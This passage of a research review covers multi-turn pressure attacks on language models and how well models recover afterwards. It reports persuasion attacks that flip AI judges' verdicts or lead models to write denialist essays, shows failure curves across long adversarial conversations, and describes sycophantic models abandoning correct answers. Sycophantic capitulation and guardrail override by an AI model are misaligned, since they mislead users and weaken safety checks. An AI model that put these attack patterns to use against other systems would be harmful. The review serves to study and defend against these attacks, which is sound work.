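The comparison of attack languages used hazard ratios calculated within each harmful task, so that easy and hard tasks would not distort the results. Relative to English, the hazard was lower in Telugu on Qwen3-Next (95% interval for the ratio, 0.44 to 0.74) and higher in Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash (1.18 to 2.08). On GPT-5.1, no language differed clearly from English. Qwen3-Next often failed to finish the harmful task in other languages because it used its tools badly, so its lower hazard doesn't necessarily mean it was safer.

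### AI judges that change their verdicts

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine leading models as judges on 14 tasks and measured how well they kept to their verdicts under pressure. After its first verdict, each judge faced ten turns of challenges. Some conversations repeated one kind of challenge: mild doubt, a counterargument, an expert's supposed opinion, or a false claim that three reviewers all disagreed with the judge. Others mixed these four. In a third kind of conversation, a second AI model read the exchange and wrote a new argument each turn.

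Retention, the share of judges keeping their first verdict, fell to around 80% under the three milder challenges and barely changed after turn 2. The claimed consensus immediately cut retention to about 73%, and it levelled off around turn 4. With the adaptive persuader, retention was about 80% after turn 1 but fell with every later turn, ending near 50%.

If flips were permanent, the adaptive persuader flipped 20% of judges in turn 1 and then an average of about 5% of the remaining judges per turn, leaving about half with their first verdict after 10 turns ($0.8 \times 0.95^9 \approx 0.50$). Some judges may have flipped and later returned to their first verdict. Retention doesn't count those flips, so the rate after turn 1 would then be above 5%.

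The curve also depends on the grading scale. The table compares binary verdicts, such as safe or unsafe, with scores from 1 to 5. On the 1 to 5 scale, a flip generally meant a change of at least two points.

| Pressure | Two-way verdicts flipped, turn 1 | Turn 10 | Five-point scores flipped, turn 1 | Turn 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
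| Expert opinion | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Claimed consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Mixed tactics | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

For the adaptive persuader, the hazard on two-way verdicts fell from about 30% in turn 1 to an average of about 5% in later turns. On five-point scores it fell only from 10% to 5%, so much of the drop in the combined hazard comes from the two-way verdicts. A judge can change a five-point score by one point without it counting as a flip, so early challenges may bring a score close to flipping and later ones may then flip it.

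There is good evidence that some cases were easier to flip than others. Judges changed their verdicts more often on items where the nine models had disagreed before any pressure, with an average correlation of 0.59. On one set of safety questions, claimed consensus flipped 37% of binary verdicts where human annotators had disagreed and 27% where they had all agreed. Both results fit the explanation that easily swayed cases fail first. But without a separate hazard for each item, the study can't rule out that judges also became firmer.

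The study's main results give higher final flip rates for the adaptive persuader than the 50% figure, ranging from 62% to 91% depending on the task and averaging about 73%. The figures differ because three models served as persuader, each in its own conversation about every item. The main results count an item as flipped if at least one of the three succeeded, while the turn-by-turn curve appears to average over them. One appendix describes the main figure as an average too, but an average should have come out near 50%. For the claimed consensus, where all the judges saw the same prepared messages, the two sets of results nearly agree, at 44% and 42%.

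Repeating the question without any challenge, or with trivial changes, altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts, so the pressure caused most of the flips. A judge's stability under repetition was a poor predictor of its stability under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest of the nine judges under repetition, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Of the flips that the adaptive persuader caused, 70% were away from the right answer.

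The researchers chose difficult items, which raised the rates for the simpler kinds of pressure. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, those rates were 5 to 13 points lower. The adaptive persuader did just as well on both, flipping 70.3% of the ordinary items and 69.7% of the difficult ones.

### Early plateaus and single steps

In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had one AI model press another to write a persuasive essay against an established fact, such as evolution or the Holocaust. Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5 397B and Grok 4.20, each played both roles across 540 five-turn conversations. A conversation counted as a failure if the target wrote such an essay at any point, even if it later retracted the essay.

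The cumulative failure rate was 6% after turn 1, 22% after turn 2 and 26% after turn 3, and turns 4 and 5 together added about two percentage points. The hazard, meaning the chance of failure in a turn given no earlier failure, was therefore 6% in turn 1, 17% in turn 2, 5% in turn 3 and a little over 1% in each of turns 4 and 5. The attacker's instructions probably explain part of this pattern. The attacker was told to change its approach if the target refused in the first two or three turns, and to use turn 5 to ask for a final version, though it sometimes tried a new argument in turn 5 anyway.

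The average also combines very different topics. Essays against evolution appeared in 24% of conversations in turn 1 and 59% by turn 5. By turn 5, essays against vaccines and essays claiming innate racial differences in intelligence had each appeared in 11% to 12% of conversations, and Holocaust-denial essays had appeared in 1 of 90. Some of these rates were low partly because of what the attacker asked for. Qwen never asked for a Holocaust-denial essay in its opening message, and asked for one on race and intelligence in only 13 of 30 conversations. The other two attackers usually did ask, and none of their 60 conversations about the Holocaust produced an essay. That is good evidence of strong resistance, although a true failure rate of about 5% could also produce no essays in 60 conversations.

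Nogueira and colleagues expect that longer conversations would add little. Their data support this for the attacker they used, whose gains had almost stopped by turn 4. The data are weaker evidence about an attacker that keeps finding new arguments, since Meta's adaptive persuader was still changing verdicts in turn 10.

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) studied pressure with no harmful aim. A user gave a model a research brief with firm requirements, such as a budget, and then kept asking it to improve the resulting proposal. At each of the first five turns, an AI judge checked whether the latest proposal still met every requirement, which gives a current rate for each turn.

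The judge found a stretched or broken requirement in 42% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals at turn 1, 79% at turn 2 and 87% at turn 5, so most of the increase came in a single turn. GPT-5.4 received the same messages, but its rate never exceeded 21% and its average score did not change. When the user only told the models to continue, neither showed a sudden jump, so Gemini's jump depended on what the user asked for and not just on the number of turns.

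Flash-Lite could still restate the requirements correctly when asked, so forgetting wasn't the cause either. Most of the failures stretched a requirement instead of breaking it. The failure rates also depended heavily on the judge. After six turns, GPT-5.4 had failed in 8% of conversations according to Claude Opus 4.6 and in 42% according to GPT-5.4 itself. But the two judges nearly agreed on how much each model's average score changed under pressure. Human raters who checked a sample found at least one clearly broken requirement in 8% of single-turn proposals and in 37% of those written under pressure.

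Kruthof scored only these two models turn by turn, with 38 conversations each under pressure. The results show that the same pressure can produce a step in one model and a flat line in another, but not which shape is more common.

### Fifty replies later

Few studies go beyond ten rounds, but *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) went to 51. It tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

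Messages from both sides are numbered in a single sequence, starting with the opening request at 0. Message 11 is therefore the model's sixth reply, and message 101 is its fifty-first. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

| Model | Request | Message 1 | Message 11 | Message 101 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-oss-20b | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-oss-20b | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
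| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These are current rates, because the conversations continued after an unsafe reply. On average, the share of safe replies fell by 47 percentage points over the first five additional replies and by 19 over the next 45. Most of the decline came early, as in the shorter studies, but the share had not leveled off.

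The figures for message 11 come from a separate experiment, in which Salmani and Lewis generated two versions of every message and followed all the resulting paths. The figures for message 101 come from 2,500 single conversations for each model and request. These large samples make the averages precise for the two requests, but they are not evidence of how the models would respond to other requests.

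There are other reasons for caution. The experiment used only one classifier and no human reviewers, and a classifier may judge a harmless reply more severely when it follows a long hostile conversation. The attacker was only as capable as the target, and all three models are small enough to run locally. A long context can change refusals even when it is only padding, and the experiment did not separate the effects of length, repetition and the model's own earlier replies.

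One result does suggest that the earlier conversation matters. In one set of conversations, the classifier labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe as the conversations went on, especially after message 30 or 40, while the model's replies kept getting less safe. If the model had reacted only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer. But Salmani and Lewis point out that a mildly worded follow-up can still pursue the original request.

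### Are rounds just more attempts?

A ten-round conversation gives an attacker ten chances to succeed, so the model's higher failure rate might come entirely from the extra chances rather than from persuasion. Many published comparisons can't rule this out. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn attack may beat another because of better prompts, better decisions during the conversation or a larger search budget.

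The agent tests by Talokar and colleagues have this problem. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average score for harmful task completion rose from 16.0 out of 100 with a single prompt to 32.3 with their multi-turn attack. But the single prompt had one try, while the multi-turn attack had up to ten plans and kept the best score. More tries don't guarantee success, though, since an older multi-turn attack designed for chatbots had up to five plans and scored only 2.2 on the same agent.

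*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in an experiment where one AI agent tried to get another to approve a flawed proposal. An agent told to persuade could keep arguing after a rejection, whereas in the comparison runs the first decision was final. The measured effect of persuasion, about 19 percentage points, therefore includes the effect of having more chances.

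Fairer comparisons give conflicting results. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) compared trained attackers limited to one turn with attackers allowed three, and gave the single-turn attackers more text to work with. Their best success rates were similar, at 73.1% and 77.4%. *MultiBreak* (2026) tested chatbots and found that, with one attempt each, multi-turn conversations exposed more failures than single prompts with the same harmful aims. But the single prompts came from a different attack method, so part of that difference may reflect the quality of each method's prompts.

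In Meta's results, ten rounds of mild doubt had far less effect than ten rounds with the adaptive persuader, so the number of rounds can't be all that matters. The adaptive persuader wrote a new message each round, while the mild doubt was the same message repeated. Repetition gives a judge little new to react to, particularly when its answers contain little randomness, so ten repetitions may amount to only one or two real attempts.

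Two explanations for the adaptive persuader's success remain: it answered the judge's objections, or it only supplied more new arguments. The mixed tactics, which offered some variety without adapting, had flipped about 30% of verdicts by the end, averaged over the two grading scales, compared with about 50% for the adaptive persuader. So that kind of variety doesn't account for the whole gain. But the mixed tactics used only four kinds of prepared message, which had to repeat within ten turns. Ten different arguments written in advance might have done better.

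Starting new conversations might also have flipped more verdicts than continuing one. The adaptive persuader flipped about 20% of verdicts in turn 1. If every item had the same 20% chance of flipping in each new conversation, ten separate one-turn conversations would flip 89% of items at least once, compared with about 50% after ten turns of one conversation. The true figure would be lower because some items are much harder to flip than others. The study did include one kind of restart, in which three persuaders each had their own ten-turn conversation. This raised the share of items flipped from about 50% with one persuader to about 73%.

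A model's earlier replies in a conversation may make similar replies more likely. Its concessions resemble the harmful examples in a many-shot prompt, and its refusals resemble the refusal examples that defenders add to such prompts. If so, the first concession would be especially important, because it would make further concessions more likely. The hazard would also be a poor guide to what happens afterwards, since survival analysis covers each conversation only up to the first failure.

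An experiment with three groups could separate these effects. In the first, the attacker would send ten different messages, each in a new conversation. In the second, it would send the same ten messages in a single conversation. In the third, it would also use a single conversation, but write each new message after reading the model's last reply. All three groups would use the same attacker, requests and judge, and an attack would count as successful if the model failed in any of its ten replies. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of the accumulated conversation, and the difference between the second and third would measure the effect of adapting to the model's replies.

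## Recovery after the pressure stops

After a user talks a model into a wrong answer and stops arguing, the argument is still in the conversation, and the model may keep giving the wrong answer. Most studies of persuasion end too early to show whether it does.

### The same question before and after

Shnaidman ran the hysteresis test on seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic subjects. In the conversations with pressure, the user argued for a randomly chosen wrong answer in three messages, then backed off, tentatively at first, and finally told the model to reset the conversation and answer from factual knowledge only.

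The table gives the hysteresis gap for five of the 14 model-test pairs. The gap is the wrong answer's probability after the reset minus its probability in a clean context.

| Model and test | Clean context | After pressure | After reset | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B, MMLU-Pro | 10% | 89% | 83% | 0.734 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU-Pro | 9% | 92% | 75% | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Pro | 8% | 97% | 34% | 0.262 |
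| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 10% | 93% | 11% | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 13% | 85% | 7% | −0.058 |

How far a model shifts under pressure is a poor predictor of how well it recovers. The pressure raised the log-odds of the wrong answer by about 4.7 for Mistral on MMLU-Pro and 4.8 for Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA. The reset reversed only 1.3 of that increase for Mistral, but 4.6 for Qwen.

All seven models had a larger gap on MMLU-Pro than on TruthfulQA, possibly because they answered fewer of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly in a clean context. Mistral, for example, got 33% right, compared with 65% on TruthfulQA. Within the Qwen family, the MMLU-Pro gap fell from 0.634 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.262 at 7 billion, but did not shrink further at 14 billion, where it was 0.272.

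A small average gap can also hide changes on individual questions. Qwen2.5 7B seemed to recover almost completely on TruthfulQA, but after the reset it got wrong 15% of the questions it had answered correctly in a clean context. It also got some right that it had missed, so its accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 66.6%.

### Instructions, summaries and deletion

Shnaidman then compared the reset with other ways of undoing the pressure. A pair counted as restored only if its average gap was within 0.025 of zero, its accuracy was at most one percentage point below the clean level, and its answer probabilities met three similar limits.

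| Attempted repair | What the model still reads | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---:|
| The user asks for a reset | The full argument | 2 |
| The user admits the claim was wrong | The full argument | 2 |
| The developer's instructions say to ignore unsupported claims | The full argument | 2 |
| The user asks the model to check the answer first | The full argument | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the argument | A note that some options came up | 11 |
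| A restatement of the task replaces the argument | A note that excludes the user's claims | 12 |
| Deletion, keeping a reset instruction | The instruction and the question | 14 |
| Deletion | Only the question | 14 |

The ordinary reset seems to have restored only one model-test pair, Gemma 2 9B on TruthfulQA, based on the published gaps and accuracies. The count of two may include Llama on the same test, whose gap was negative but outside the limit. With either count, instructions rarely worked while the argument was still present.

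Full deletion was bound to work because it leaves a prompt identical to the clean context. The summaries are a better test because they keep a record that a conversation took place. Neither summary indicates which answer the user had favoured, so the few failures may come from the new wording and the strict limits rather than from remaining pressure.

The gap nearly disappeared only when the whole argument was removed. For five pairs with large gaps, the average gap was 0.462 with the full argument, 0.408 without the most insistent message, 0.278 with only the mildest message, and 0.001 with all three messages removed. A single message saying that the wrong answer "might" be right left 60% of the full gap, even though the user had since asked for a reset. A filter that removed only aggressive messages would therefore leave most of the gap.

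### Adding evidence instead

Shnaidman also tried keeping the whole argument and adding a passage labelled as trusted evidence. Average accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after an ordinary reset, and the models chose the user's wrong answer on 4.3% of questions, compared with 41.2%. The passage came from the test's own answer key and raised accuracy well above what the models achieved with no pressure, so it supplied new knowledge as well as undoing the damage.

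Deleting a conversation brings back the model's original answer, which may itself be wrong. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested ways to correct errors that models made without any pressure and repeated when the user asked again. Of 81 such errors by Qwen2.5 7B, starting a new chat corrected none, while telling the model the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

Tran also gave four models a single sentence retrieved by a search system. The top-ranked sentence repaired only 22% to 27% of the errors, because it often lacked the answer. The best sentence that contained the answer repaired 67% to 76%, and the best one without it repaired 2% to 12%. Sentences without the answer could also make models abandon up to 70% of their correct answers. A real system may therefore not get the improvement that Shnaidman got from the answer key.

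*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. When a user and a more credible source each backed a different wrong answer, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

The models that resisted users most also tended to resist better evidence. Opus 5 adopted suggestions 21% of the time when they came from the user and 27% of the time when they came from a credible source. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct. A model like Opus 5 may need correction less often but respond less to evidence when it does. Shapira and colleagues measured only whether models gave in, so they did not test recovery.

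### The user's words or the model's own

Shnaidman's controls rule out several simple explanations. A neutral conversation of the same length left a gap of −0.007, so length wasn't the cause. Implausible wrong answers, which averaged 0.01% probability in a clean context, still ended at 23%. When Qwen2.5 1.5B was given the options again under different letters, it picked the old letter at about the chance rate, but the wrong answer's text 55% of the time on TruthfulQA and 60% on MMLU-Pro. The effect therefore depends on the answer's content, not its position in the list.

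The control that only mentions the wrong answer is less decisive. One sentence saying that "some people" mention it left a gap of 0.165, more than half the average gap of 0.303 left by full pressure. The model's only earlier reply in this control was a prepared acknowledgement, so it had never chosen the wrong answer itself. The user's text alone can therefore cause part of the effect. The rest could come from the stronger, repeated claims or from the model's own wrong answers, which also stay in the conversation. Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these two sources.

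A model's own answers can lead to later mistakes even when the user is honest. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models the details of a task either all at once or over several messages. The abstract reports 39% lower performance over several messages, though the introduction gives a smaller fall, from 90% to 65%. The models often guessed missing details, offered a full solution too early and then relied on it after learning more. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models don't recover once they go wrong. Their conversations ended once the user had revealed every detail, so the finding covers recovery during the task, not after extra help.

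Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the role of those earlier answers directly in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They replayed the user's messages from nearly 3,000 such conversations to five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced every earlier reply from the model with "Acknowledged" and had the model write a new final answer. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, because losses on some tasks offset much of the gain on others. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that call software functions but fell by 13 on programming tasks, where a model may need the code it has already written. Among tasks marked simply right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

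The gain didn't come from shortening the conversation. On a subset of 264 conversations, repeating the filler to match the length of the original replies raised scores by 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the short filler.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of them. They tried about six replacements per conversation, so luck probably contributed to this rate. When they ran 60 of the most effective replacements three times each, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time.

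The same method could settle the question Shnaidman left open. One version of the pressure conversation would keep the user's claims and replace the model's replies with a neutral phrase. Another would keep the model's wrong replies and remove the user's claims. Comparing the gaps would show how much the claims and the wrong replies each contribute.

### How long a habit lasts

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model repeats refusals, factual errors and sycophancy (going along with what the user believes) from one answer to the next. For each behaviour, they calculated the chance that an answer shows it when the previous answer did, plus the chance that an answer doesn't show it when the previous answer didn't. The sum is 1 if the previous answer has no influence and 2 if the behaviour never changes.

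Across three open models, the sum averaged almost 1.6 for refusals, 1.14 to 1.33 for sycophancy and about 1.1 for factual errors. It ranged from 0.99 to 1.40 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers tested only for sycophancy and factual errors.

These figures probably overstate the influence of earlier answers, because Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other. A model that refuses one harmful request would often refuse a similar one even without seeing the first. Most of the persistence disappeared when they shuffled the topics. They attribute this to the loss of a coherent conversation, but we would also expect it if the similarity between neighboring questions had caused the persistence.

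A better test on Llama 3.1 8B kept the question fixed and varied the behaviour in the previous answer. The sums were 1.17 and 1.05 on two sets of refusal questions, 1.20 and 1.13 for sycophancy, and 1.03 for factual errors. Earlier answers had some influence, but less than the main results suggest.

### Comparison with a magnet

The standard example of hysteresis in physics is a piece of iron that stays magnetised after an outside magnetic field returns to zero. With no field, the iron can stay magnetised in either of two opposite directions, depending on its history. A system with two stable states under the same conditions is called bistable.

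Shnaidman's results don't show that language models are bistable, because the model's input differs between the two conditions. The final question is the same, but the input with pressure also includes the argument. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) makes the same point about language models in general, which handle each query in isolation unless someone includes the earlier text. The relevant history is in the visible transcript, and removing it restores the model. Iron's magnetisation is in the metal itself, so reversing it takes an opposing field or some other treatment, such as heat.

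A conversation could still be bistable, because each reply becomes part of the next input. One wrong answer might make another so likely that the conversation never recovers, while a conversation that started well stays correct. One could test this by sending the same long series of neutral messages after a conversation with pressure and after one without it. If the failure rates converged, the effect of the pressure would be temporary. If they stayed apart however long the test ran, that would be good evidence of two stable states. Shnaidman measured the effect of each repair only once, immediately afterward.

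The figures from Simhi and colleagues give a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose only the previous answer matters and the sum of the two chances is $s$. If one conversation starts with the behaviour and another without it, the difference in their probability of showing it after $t$ more answers is

$$(s-1)^t$$

With their highest average, 1.59, 7% of the initial difference remains after five answers. With the fixed-question figure of 1.17, less than 3% remains after two. But this calculation can't rule out bistability, because it assumes that the chances never change, and under that assumption the difference fades for any sum strictly between 0 and 2. Simhi and colleagues also found weaker effects from answers two and three steps back, so the real decline may be slower. In Salmani and Lewis's 101-message study, replies kept getting less safe even as many of the user's messages grew milder,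 but that user never stopped pursuing the harmful request.

Slow recovery can easily be mistaken for a second stable state. The agents in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* had a simulated mood, stored outside the language model. A hostile user lowered this mood, then became friendly at turn 14. By the end of the 25-turn conversation, the mood had recovered in all five runs with moderate inertia but in none with the strongest inertia. However, the mood equations have only one resting point when the tone of the conversation is constant. At the strongest setting, a disturbance takes about 27 turns to shrink by half, so the test ended too soon to show the recovery.

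### Agents that keep notes

Deleting the conversation may not be enough if an agent has lasting memory, because it may already have saved a false claim to its notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) reports that on tasks in a different domain from the original claim, the failure rate was 43.4% when the agent had saved the claim and 17.8% when the claim stayed in the first chat.

Adding a correction to an agent's notes doesn't always help. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026), agents stored a verified correction, but notes derived from the old answer crowded out the correction when the agents searched their memory. Exposure to the old answer stayed high and nearly constant in later tests, even after the agents stopped writing new notes. A complete repair would therefore have to remove both the old answer and the notes derived from it.

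Agents can also lose track of what the user agreed to. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), a personal agent called Hermes kept outdated information in 27% to 47% of cases after the user revised it. Across the study's two agents, 86% to 100% of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged appeared in memory as confirmed facts, so a person or model reading those notes later couldn't tell unsupported claims from established ones.

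A successful correction may not last. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose notes placed it in the wrong room. An update corrected the location, but a later one made it wrong again. A false note about the contents of a pot remained after that correction, then became vague and disappeared without being corrected. A test that checked the notes only once could have counted either error as fixed.

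### Finding the faulty turn

Deleting the whole conversation history restores a model's original behaviour, but it also removes what the user has said. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, measured the effect on reply quality in real conversations, using GPT-5.2 and three open models. Deleting the whole history made replies much worse. Replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often kept quality as high as with the full history, and used about an eighth as much text.

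This suggests that summaries like Shnaidman's could work in everyday use, but only if they leave out the false claim. Shnaidman used a prepared text that named no answer, whereas a model that summarised the argument accurately might repeat the claim and bring the problem back.

A more selective way to repair a conversation is to look for the exchange that went wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) introduces Loci, a system for conversations in which an assistant narrows down a list of possibilities, as in Twenty Questions. If the assistant misunderstands one answer, it may rule out the right possibility and never consider it again. After a wrong guess, Loci estimates which earlier step caused the error.

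Suppose the assistant has recorded that the user is thinking of a bird that can fly and eats fish. It guesses a pelican, which is wrong, and the remaining candidates are a penguin, a flightless cormorant, a sparrow and an ostrich. Loci gives each candidate a weight based on how many recorded facts would have to be wrong. If each fact has a 90% chance of being right, the penguin, the cormorant and the sparrow each conflict with one fact and get a weight of $0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.081$. The ostrich conflicts with two and gets $0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.009$. The chance that a fact is wrong is the share of the total weight held by candidates that conflict with it:

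| Recorded fact | Candidates that conflict with it | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---:|
| It is a bird | None | 0% |
| It can fly | Penguin, cormorant, ostrich | 68% |
| It eats fish | Sparrow, ostrich | 36% |

The chances that each fact is wrong can add up to more than 100% because several facts may be wrong at once. Loci starts with the fact most likely to be wrong. It deletes the fact if the chance is high, asks the user to confirm it if the chance is moderate, and otherwise leaves it alone.

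In free-form games played by Llama 3.1 8B, recovery took an average of 8.1 further exchanges with Loci, 20.2 when the assistant checked its most recent facts first, and 41.8 when it started again from scratch. In conversations about practical requests such as hotel bookings, starting again took only 3.2 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for Loci, probably because the assistant could easily ask for the lost details again. The best repair therefore depends on how hard it is to recover the deleted information.

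Llama took longer to recover when it chose which facts to check for its own mistake than when Loci chose them. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the misunderstanding behind the error may also distort the model's diagnosis, which is a reason to have a separate system diagnose the error.

Loci needs a complete list of possible answers and a user whose goal doesn't change. Its tests also relied on the user truthfully confirming or rejecting each recorded fact, but an attacker who had planted a false claim could confirm it.

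## Setting limits, alarms and resets from the curve

A company that runs a chatbot can limit the pressure an attacker applies, raise an alarm when a conversation looks dangerous, and reset a conversation by removing the text that caused the trouble. The best settings depend on the shape of the failure curve and on ordinary users, who sometimes have good reasons to write long prompts, repeat a question or argue with a model.

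### A steady rise

If each step in pressure adds the same amount to the failure rate, the curve has no obvious point at which to set a limit. The operator has to weigh the expected harm of allowing one more step against what ordinary users would lose without it.

Suppose an operator wants to cap the number of rounds in a conversation. One conversation in 1,000 is an attack, each extra round raises the attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, and a successful attack does as much damage as denying ordinary users 1,000 useful rounds. The expected harm of allowing one more round, measured in useful rounds per conversation, is

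$$0.001 \times 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 0.01$$

The operator should therefore keep raising the cap as long as more than 1% of conversations would make good use of the next round. If a successful attack did ten times as much damage, the cutoff would be 10% and the cap would be lower. Only the one percentage point comes from the curve. The other numbers come from usage records and a judgement about harm, which is usually the least certain.

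A power law has no natural stopping point either, and small errors in its exponent can change the limit substantially. In the many-shot formula with $K=0$, the attack becomes reliable at $(C/L)^{1/\alpha}$ examples. If $C/L$ is 4, that is 16 examples when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 32 when it is 0.4. An operator who estimated 0.4 when the true value was 0.5 would therefore set the limit twice as high as intended.

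### A threshold

When failures rise sharply at a threshold, the limit should be set below the steep part of the curve. The midpoint is a poor choice because half the cases have failed by then. How far below the steep part to set the limit depends on how much individual cases differ in the pressure at which they fail.

In the invented image-classifier example, most inputs had thresholds around 4, with a standard deviation of 1. To add no more than about one percentage point to the failure rate, the tester would have to limit changes to about 1.7. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit could be as high as 3.77. A steep curve therefore allows a limit closer to the midpoint, if the tester has measured the spread and the model doesn't change.

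The most fragile cases are the hardest to find. The weakest of 50 test requests is usually less fragile than the weakest of 5,000, so a margin based on a small test will tend to be too narrow. Training adds more variation, since near a threshold even changing the random seed can affect whether an attack works.

### A fall followed by another rise

A single cap on the number of harmful examples may not be enough if the failure curve has two peaks. With a role-play instruction, Llama 3.1 70B failed on 49% of requests with two harmful examples, on none with 16, and on 85% with 512. A cap of 256 examples would prevent the failures at 512 but not those at two.

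Testers can easily miss the early peak if they look for a limit by repeatedly halving the range. That method assumes that if 16 examples are safe, fewer must be safe too. But an attacker can use any number up to the cap, so the operator needs the highest failure rate anywhere in the allowed range:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(x) = \max_{u \le x} R(u)$$

Llama's worst-case failure rate is at least 49% for every cap from 2 to 256. Lowering the cap from 256 to 16 would therefore inconvenience ordinary users without reducing the worst case, and the operator would do better to block the role-play instruction. The true risk could be higher, because different requests may fail at different levels and an attacker can try several.

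### When two attacks combine

A limit that works against one kind of pressure can fail when an attacker adds another. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, with the invented values used earlier, the log-odds of failure after $N$ harmful examples are $b + \sqrt{N}$. If $b$ is −9, a limit of 36 examples gives log-odds of −3, or a failure rate of 5%. If a second attack adds 3 to the log-odds, they rise to zero and the failure rate at the same limit is 50%.

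Testing each attack separately would not reveal this. On its own, the second attack raises the failure rate only from 0.01% to 0.25%. A tester who saw 5% for one attack and 0.25% for the other might expect a little over 5% for the two combined.

If the operator wants the log-odds of failure to stay at or below $\ell$, and a second attack adds $d$, the limit is

$$N = (\ell - b - d)^2$$

as long as the expression in brackets isn't negative. The table gives the limits for $b=-9$, rounded down.

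| Highest acceptable failure rate | Examples alone | With a second attack that adds 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 36 | 9 |
| 1% | 19 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 4 | No safe limit |

The last row has no safe limit because the second attack alone causes failure 0.25% of the time. A cautious operator who chose 19 examples, expecting a 1% failure rate, would see 16% under the combined attack. Repeated attempts increase the risk further. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 14 independent attempts have a better than even chance of at least one success.

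The additive rule is an assumption here, because Bigelow and colleagues tested it by combining examples with steering, which acts on a model's internals, while most attackers can send only text. Two text attacks might add less than the formula predicts if they exploit the same weakness, or more if they reinforce each other. Combining text attacks can have a large effect, as it did when Hughes and colleagues added harmful examples to repeated attempts.

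Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Two kinds of pressure at five levels each need 25 tests, and four kinds need 625. Testing only the most likely pairs takes fewer tests, and the limit can include a margin for an unknown extra rise in failure. In the example, a margin of 2 in log-odds lowers the 5% limit from 36 examples to 16.

### Resets and stand-down levels

If pressure has lasting effects, the operator should remove the whole argument from the conversation, because telling the model to ignore it rarely works. Ending the conversation is a simple way to delete everything, but the user can paste the argument into a new conversation. An alarm should therefore stay on the account for some time after the conversation ends. If an agent keeps notes, the operator should remove the argument from those too.

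When the operator can't delete the history because the user still needs it, the alarm should stay on until the risk falls to a stand-down level below the alarm level. Suppose the alarm goes on at 36 harmful examples, where the failure rate is 5%. Old examples then drop out of the context, but the model's own concessions remain and keep the log-odds of failure 2 higher than they were at the same number of examples on the way up. At 25 examples, the failure rate is now 12% instead of 1.8%. It returns to 5% only at 16 examples, so the operator shouldn't turn off the alarm before then.

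A gap between the levels also prevents an alarm from switching on and off when a noisy risk score hovers around one value. But the score should measure how the model behaves. If it measures only how hard the user is pushing, it will fall as soon as the user becomes polite, even if the model is still giving wrong answers.

Shnaidman's recovery criteria could serve as a stand-down test. Besides the limits on the hysteresis gap (0.025) and on lost accuracy, they set three limits on how far the model's answer probabilities may differ from those in a clean context, averaged over a set of questions:

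- The probability of the correct answer is at most 2.5 percentage points lower.
- Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options, is at most 0.1 higher.
- The probability of the model's favourite option is at most 10 points lower.

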